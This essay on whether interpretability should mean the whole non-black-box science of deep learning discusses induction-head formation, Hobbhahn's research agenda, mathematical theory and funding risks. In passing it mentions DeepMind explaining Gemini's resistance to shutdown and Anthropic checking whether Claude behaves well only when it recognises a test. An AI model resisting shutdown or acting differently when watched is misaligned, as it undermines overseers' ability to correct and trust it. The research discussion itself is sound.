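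### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads are the clearest case where the two kinds of research overlap. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson's team compared checkpoints from one training run and found that, early on, having seen a pair of tokens before did not improve the model's predictions. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed, and the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Other researchers had found the change as early as 64 million tokens, and it was unclear what determined the timing.

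Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, set out to predict it. They trained small transformers on a billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each. To find induction heads, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They then varied the batch size B (how many passages the model reads before each update of its weights) and the context size C (how many tokens a passage contains). The number of updates before the heads began to form fitted this formula:

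U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 32 passages, it predicts about 2,200 updates, or 71 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, which helps to explain why earlier reports disagreed. The number of parameters made no significant difference. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed timings correlated at 0.986.

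That correlation seems to come from the same runs that Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast for new runs. They did repeat six of the settings with two more random starts each, and the timing hardly changed. But the exponents come from fitting a curve, as in scaling laws, and no theory yet explains their values.

The experiments also suggest why the heads form. Models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them. Short passages contain few repeated pairs of tokens, so the researchers kept the length fixed and changed how many passages contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they started to form. Because this experiment changed the training process, it supports a causal claim about where the circuit comes from, which studying a finished model alone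 could not do.

Two other studies investigate why the heads appear so abruptly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. The heads still developed when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the period when the heads normally appear. This resembles the case of the two birds, where steady learning also produces a sudden result. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 quantities that change during training. Three of them grew large and together made up an induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the head emerged in much the same way, and slightly sooner. A circuit inside a nonlinear network can thus have learning dynamics simple enough to follow, at least on an artificial task.

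*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks features instead of attention heads. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that takes activations from several checkpoints and learns one dictionary of features for all of them. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint. If that vector is close to zero at an early checkpoint and long at a later one, the feature probably appeared in between.

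A circuit and an ability can appear together without the circuit causing the ability. Switching off an induction head in the finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it. A better test is to change when the mechanism forms and see whether the ability's timing changes too. According to Biderman and colleagues, another team changed when a language model developed an internal representation of sentence structure, and confirmed that this development caused the later jump in grammatical ability.

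The circuit may also keep changing after the ability has appeared. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time (one has more in total). About two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit were already there after 0.3% to 2% of training. But many other early heads later stopped working as induction heads, so the early and final circuits shared only about a third of all the heads that belonged to either. For example, if four of ten early heads remained in a final circuit of six, they would make up two-thirds of that circuit but only a third of the 12 heads that belonged to either.

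Some of the heads that dropped out came to attend mostly to the first token of a text, and the model no longer needed them for induction. Others came to detect repeated tokens, which is one step of induction, so removing them still hurt performance. Xu's method for identifying induction heads had missed these. His study is a single-author preprint, and the published checkpoints for two of the models start only after 2 billion and 20 billion tokens, so he could not see how their first induction heads formed. If the result holds, a diagram of the finished circuit may leave out many of the heads that first made the model capable of induction.

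## The case for a non-black-box science of deep learning

Studies of how induction heads form combine research on a circuit with research on training. One could use "interpretability" for both, and more generally for any scientific study of neural networks that uses weights, activations, gradients or the history of a training run, rather than only inputs and outputs.

This proposal seems to have no single author. One can assemble it from a research agenda by Marius Hobbhahn, calls for a mathematical theory of neural networks, and arguments that explanations should carry over to future models. None of these writers appears to equate interpretability with the whole science, and Hobbhahn treats it as only one part.

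### Hobbhahn's agenda

Hobbhahn's 2022 Alignment Forum post *Science of Deep Learning* takes its title from a phrase he had heard from others in AI safety. He used it to mean, roughly, "understanding DL systems and how they learn concepts". He proposed that researchers state a precise hypothesis about something networks do, then test and refine it until they are highly confident that it is true or false. The hypothesis doesn't have to be mathematical, but two people must be able to agree on an experiment that would count as evidence for or against it.

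A project might start with a puzzling phenomenon such as grokking. Researchers would retrain networks under different conditions to see when it appears, then examine neurons and activations to find out what is happening. If they thought they had found a circuit for animals, they might check whether it is also active when the text mentions a cuckoo clock. A hypothesis that passed checks like this would suggest a broader one. Hobbhahn hoped that one person with automated tools could eventually understand an important component of a network in less than 24 hours.

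He suggested several ways to tell whether understanding had improved:

- Researchers predict whether a network will learn some property before they train it, from its size, settings, data and computing power alone.
- They look at a model's circuits and predict whether it has learned, say, two-digit addition, before they test it.
- They find the part of a network responsible for a task using very few prompts, perhaps ten.
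- They explain a particular behaviour mechanistically within a time limit, for instance by finding a "car circuit" in a language model within an hour.

Before training, there is no trained network to inspect, so predicting what a network will learn doesn't require access to its internals. Hobbhahn's science of deep learning is therefore not restricted to white-box methods.

In a longer document, *Marius' alignment agenda*, he asked why large models can do arithmetic that smaller ones can't, and whether such abilities appear suddenly. Researchers often compare a model only with one ten times its size, so gradual improvement could look like a jump. He also asked why training on human ratings of answers works with so little data. By his reading, 50,000 to 100,000 prompts were enough for a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters to outperform the original with 175 billion. He proposed looking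 at which parts of the network this training changes most.

Hobbhahn named Anthropic's work on polysemanticity and an analysis of grokking by Nanda and Tom Lieberum as the research closest to what he had in mind. Both are interpretability by almost any definition, but he wrote that the research he wanted was "not limited to" mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability can be a large part of the science of deep learning without being the whole of it. Hobbhahn has since told readers not to assume that he still stands behind everything in the document, because he later adopted a more specific agenda at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

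### An argument in four steps

Someone who wants to go further than Hobbhahn and treat interpretability as the whole non-black-box science could argue as follows:

1. The methods that people already call interpretability share no single goal or technique.
2. What they share is that they look inside networks.
3. Explanations of one network need general laws about how networks learn.
4. The field is therefore best defined by its object, which is neural networks and their training, and by its access to more than inputs and outputs.

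Interpretability methods differ widely. Sharkey and colleagues discuss scientific and engineering goals side by side, and a probe that filters requests has little in common with a graph that traces one answer. Someone could still say that the aim of understanding unites interpretability, just as the aim of health unites medicine even though doctors set bones, prescribe drugs and run vaccination campaigns. The filter would then be an application of that understanding. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) similarly calls interpretability the science of making huge AI models more comprehensible to people, and recommends a physics-like perspective alongside the usual one, which dissects a model as a biologist would. This wide definition rests on an aim and doesn't mention access.

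Interpretability methods all look inside networks only if one first excludes those that don't. The Google DeepMind researchers who explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown called work that doesn't look inside "black-box interpretability". "Looking inside" is also narrower than "going beyond inputs and outputs". In Casper's parable about photo labels, Bob finds the fault by examining the training data. Because he uses evidence from the model's training history, he satisfies the proposed definition, but he never looks at a weight or an activation, so he doesn't do what supposedly unites the field.

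The claim about general laws has more support. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that very advanced AI will probably look quite different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that applies beyond them. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, another forum post, suggests that researchers can look for such knowledge now, because if future systems are also neural networks, some regularities in how networks learn and how their abilities grow with size will probably hold for them too.

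A mathematician who commented on Gao's post raised a further difficulty. Researchers might be able to explain a network on every small region of its possible inputs and still have no explanation of the whole. Network A, the six-weight network that finds the larger of two numbers, has four such regions:

| Inputs | Output of network A |
|---|---|
| x₂ positive, x₁ larger than x₂ | x₁ |
| x₂ positive, x₁ smaller than x₂ | x₂ |
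| x₂ negative, x₁ larger than x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
| x₂ negative, x₁ smaller than x₂ | 0 |

One short sentence covers all four rows here. Nobody could list all the regions of a language model, and without a general theory we don't know whether a short sentence could describe them.

Still, many explanations don't rely on general laws. Anthropic didn't need a theory of how models learn to recognise tests to ask whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well only when it recognises one. Nanda and colleagues explained the adding network first, then used the result to study its training. Even if interpretability did depend on a theory of learning, it wouldn't have to include one, just as medicine depends on chemistry though most chemists don't do medicine.

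### Calls for a mathematical theory

*On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, a forum post from early 2023, gives the most detailed case for general laws. It argues that methods which work on small models may never become reliable on large ones without a much better mathematical framework. So far, mathematicians have mostly responded to what others observed, either by adding rigour or by building a narrow model of one phenomenon. The post's goal is a theory that eventually produces its own insights and predictions, as the mathematics of symmetry did in physics.

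The post's main example is algebraic topology, which studies shapes by assigning algebra to them. Its ideas are intuitive, such as that a shape can have a hole in it, but the rigorous version begins with tedious rules. One rule gives the boundary of a triangle with corners P, Q and R as

PQ + QR − PR,

where PQ is the edge from P to Q. The boundary of an edge is its end minus its start, so the boundary of this loop is

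(Q − P) + (R − Q) − (R − P) = 0.

A zero means the loop is closed. If the shape contains the three edges but not the triangle's interior, the loop is closed without being the boundary of anything, and the calculation reveals a hole. The same method works for shapes with too many dimensions to picture. A theory of neural networks might also have to begin with small models and details that seem remote from the safety of a large one. The writer expects this to take experienced researchers many years, and accepts that it can help only if dangerous AI is still a long way off.

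The writer was unsure whether networks trained by gradient descent are "natural" enough for mathematics to describe them well. One commenter replied that networks are physical systems like any other, and that existing mathematics might be enough, since an influential analysis of transformer circuits had used only standard algebra. Another doubted the project could succeed because theorists had tried for years without significant practical results. The rules for choosing step sizes are evidence against this claim, though they help people train models rather than understand what the models have learned.

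A position paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), calls for statistical foundations that relate structure in the training data to structure inside models, and both to how models generalise. One candidate is singular learning theory, which Hoogland presents in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Much of the theory concerns how many settings of the weights fit the data almost equally well. For a single weight w, if the error is w², it is below 0.0001 only when w lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is w⁴, it is below 0.0001 when w lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The theory relates such differences to how well a network generalises. Hoogland hopes that people will one day control a model's abilities and values as precisely as materials scientists design substances.

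The experimental science that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe is compatible with these calls if experiments show what a theory should explain. But the call for a mathematical theory does not support merging interpretability with the science of deep learning. The 2023 post calls for a theory developed with the safety of powerful systems in mind, and warns that people interested in the "science of deep learning" may not share that concern.

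### Five examples

Under the proposed definition, research must use evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs, and its purpose must be to find out what networks learn, or how, when or why they learn it. Google DeepMind's scope requires only that research either work with internals or explain behaviour.

| Example | Evidence beyond inputs and outputs | Studies what or how networks learn | Proposed definition | DeepMind's scope |
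|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law fitted to loss | No | Yes | Out | Probably out |
| Order in which a linear network learns | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Circuit followed through training | Yes | Yes | In | In |
| Probe used as a monitor | Yes | No | Out | In |
| Explanation drawn from written reasoning | No | Yes | Out | In |

Scaling laws are the hardest result to classify as black-box or non-black-box. They describe a model's loss, which researchers calculate from its predictions. One could count the model's size, data and computing power as training history and include the laws on that basis. But then nearly any comparison of test scores between a small model and a large one would also qualify, since developers often publish the sizes. Excluding scaling laws, however, leaves out some of the most useful regularities in the science of deep learning. A derivation of a scaling law from the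 way networks learn features would count as non-black-box, even if it produced the same formula.

The linear network that learned about the gull and the duck qualifies because its equations describe how two weights change during training and explain why it learned the stronger pattern first. The weights were symbols in a derivation, so no one had to examine a trained model. Many interpretability researchers would find it odd to include this work in their field, because a trained linear network only multiplies its inputs by a fixed table of numbers, which leaves little to interpret.

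Most of the people who disagree about the other four examples could accept this one, which follows a circuit through training. Xu tracked attention heads across checkpoints and used activations to find out when each head began or stopped working as an induction head.

The probes in Gemini read activations, but Google uses them to make decisions about requests. They would meet the second condition if researchers used them to study, for example, whether a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful. Whether a probe fits the definition therefore depends on how it is used. That is reasonable for a definition of a science, since instruments such as thermometers also have uses outside science.

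A definition that requires access to a model's internals excludes the explanation of Gemini's shutdown behaviour, because the researchers used only what the model wrote and did. If they had also trained a probe for conflicting instructions, and it had merely agreed with the transcripts, the study would have qualified, even though the important evidence would still have come from the changed prompt and timing. Access to internals is therefore a poor guide to how good an explanation is.

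The proposal and DeepMind's scope differ on whether the monitor and the written reasoning count as interpretability. The proposed definition covers only one cell of the DeepMind team's table, for work that uses internals and aims at understanding, but it extends that cell from finished models to training. The scaling law arguably also falls within DeepMind's scope, because the team counts general questions about how a model is likely to behave as interpretability.

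### Breadth and neglect

A reader commenting on *Science of Deep Learning* called the field one of the least useful areas for people interested in alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and thought mechanistic interpretability a better choice. The reader saw the field as an umbrella for several branches of academic machine learning, all unresolved despite much effort, and so saw little reason to expect quick progress. The reader added that many people already wanted to know why machine learning works.

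Somebody replied to the critic that gradient descent works so well that people neglect to understand it, and that easy discoveries remain everywhere. The two disagreed less than it seemed, because the critic meant that the general goal attracts plenty of researchers, while the other person was thinking of questions close to interpretability, such as how training affects whether neurons become polysemantic. Hobbhahn was less interested in some parts of the science, such as comparing two versions of gradient descent, which he thought had little to do with alignment and already received enough attention.

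These are mostly arguments about which research to do, so refuting them all would not show that the wide definition is right. The definition's breadth is a bigger problem. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) limited interpretability to the study of a trained network and set aside "a much broader field of understanding the general neural network methodology". Robert Kirk, a PhD student who commented on an overview of mechanistic interpretability, divided that broader field further, using "science of deep learning" for robust observations that nobody has explained mathematically and treating deep learning theory as a different kind of work.

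The broader field also has its own workshops, such as the 2024 NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods and *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)* at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The ICLR organisers say that people still understand little about why deep learning succeeds, which supports the reply that easy discoveries remain. But a field with its own name and workshops has little to gain from being renamed interpretability, and learning theorists might well resent a new label for their work, as language-processing researchers did.

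### Faster progress in capabilities

Hobbhahn admitted that people who understand a technology better can usually make it more powerful, but he thought that alignment depends on understanding more than progress in capabilities does. He added that researchers could keep risky results private or share them only with people they trust, and he expected some of the work to be private from the start.

His critic found this case harder to make for the science of deep learning than for interpretability. For example, someone studying training might discover that only certain parts of a component matter for performance, remove the rest, make the model larger and get a better model. A science of AI might also make systems more powerful long before it showed anyone how to align them.

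The step-size rules fit the critic's description, since engineers use them to save computing power when they train large models. But a narrow definition of interpretability doesn't avoid the problem. Potts, who credits induction heads with improvements to a rival type of language model, is frustrated when people say that interpretability is by definition only analysis. Whether research speeds up capabilities depends on the particular result, and no definition will separate the dangerous results from the others.

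The definition could still affect which projects get money. If step-size rules counted as interpretability, their inventors could apply for the grants that charities now give for mechanistic interpretability. A funder who relied on the label might then pay for faster AI progress by mistake.

### Tests that eliminate bad ideas

Furman, in a forum post, complains that research on understanding networks has no reliable way to get rid of bad ideas. People who build models abandon a new design if it does worse on a standard benchmark, so they can work quickly, with weak statistics, and still make progress. But no benchmark measures whether an account of a network's internals makes sense. Furman's examples are saliency maps, studies of individual neurons and sparse autoencoders. Each attracted a lot of excitement, and then later work found that much of the insight was noise, was easy to fake or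 held only in selected cases. Furman grants that sparse autoencoders may still be promising.

Furman also recalls a study in which researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502, an old computer chip whose workings engineers know completely. They disabled parts of the chip and looked for patterns in its activity. Their results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. The title of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that there were similar worries about interpretability by 2020.

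One commenter proposed testing methods on networks whose algorithm is already known. Furman liked the idea but said that researchers can't be sure a realistically trained network learned the algorithm they expected, and that a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble a real one. Another commenter said that predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for a test, because anyone can predict what a network will do by running it. That is true of ordinary inputs, but running a model doesn't predict what will happen after a change to its internals, or on inputs nobody has thought to try.

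Gao's strict measures can't supply the missing tests, because every existing method fails them. Researchers have to use weaker versions to tell good ideas from bad ones. Gao also sees little incentive for researchers to write more rigorous explanations of simple behaviours, since these look no more impressive than the earlier, looser ones. He thinks the field should value rigour more.

A wide definition would bring in research that already has good tests. The step-size rules, for example, clearly fail if a wider transformer trains best at a step size other than the predicted one. But calling both these results and a plausible label for a latent "interpretability" wouldn't make the label any better supported. Someone who read that "interpretability research has shown" something would have to check whether the evidence was a derivation, a fitted curve, an intervention or a label. A defender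 of the wide definition could reply that biology includes both controlled experiments and field observations, and that interpretability in the narrower senses already mixes standards of evidence. Both points are fair, so the wide definition differs from the narrower ones only in how much it mixes those standards.

A field with two measures of success also risks neglecting one of them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticising Google DeepMind's change of strategy, argues that understanding and intervention don't get equal treatment, because "the metric one eats the other". Projects survive if they beat black-box methods on a task, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Something similar could happen in a broad science of deep learning, where a formula that predicts when a circuit forms is easier to score than an explanation of how the circuit works.

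### A name for reverse engineering

People who prefer a narrow definition want to protect the aim of reverse engineering networks into algorithms, which is easy to lose. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger says he doesn't consider prediction and control the core idea of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in the field often talk about reverse engineering, but he thinks they don't take those words seriously in much of their work. He and his collaborators have tried to define exactly when a network realises an algorithm. Under the wide definition, a researcher could have a successful career in interpretability without ever asking when a network does this.

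Reverse engineering could keep a narrower name inside a wider field, but the available names, "mechanistic interpretability" and "ambitious", have already become ambiguous. Even "mechanistic" alone no longer refers specifically to circuits. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview about the proposed theory of how networks learn, Jamie Simon also calls that theory "mechanistic".

The wide field doesn't have this difficulty, because "science of deep learning" already describes it and leaves room for scaling laws. Anyone who wants to exclude black-box evidence can add "non-black-box". In Hobbhahn's arrangement, interpretability is a large part of that science, which keeps work on circuits connected to work on training and lets both groups keep their names.
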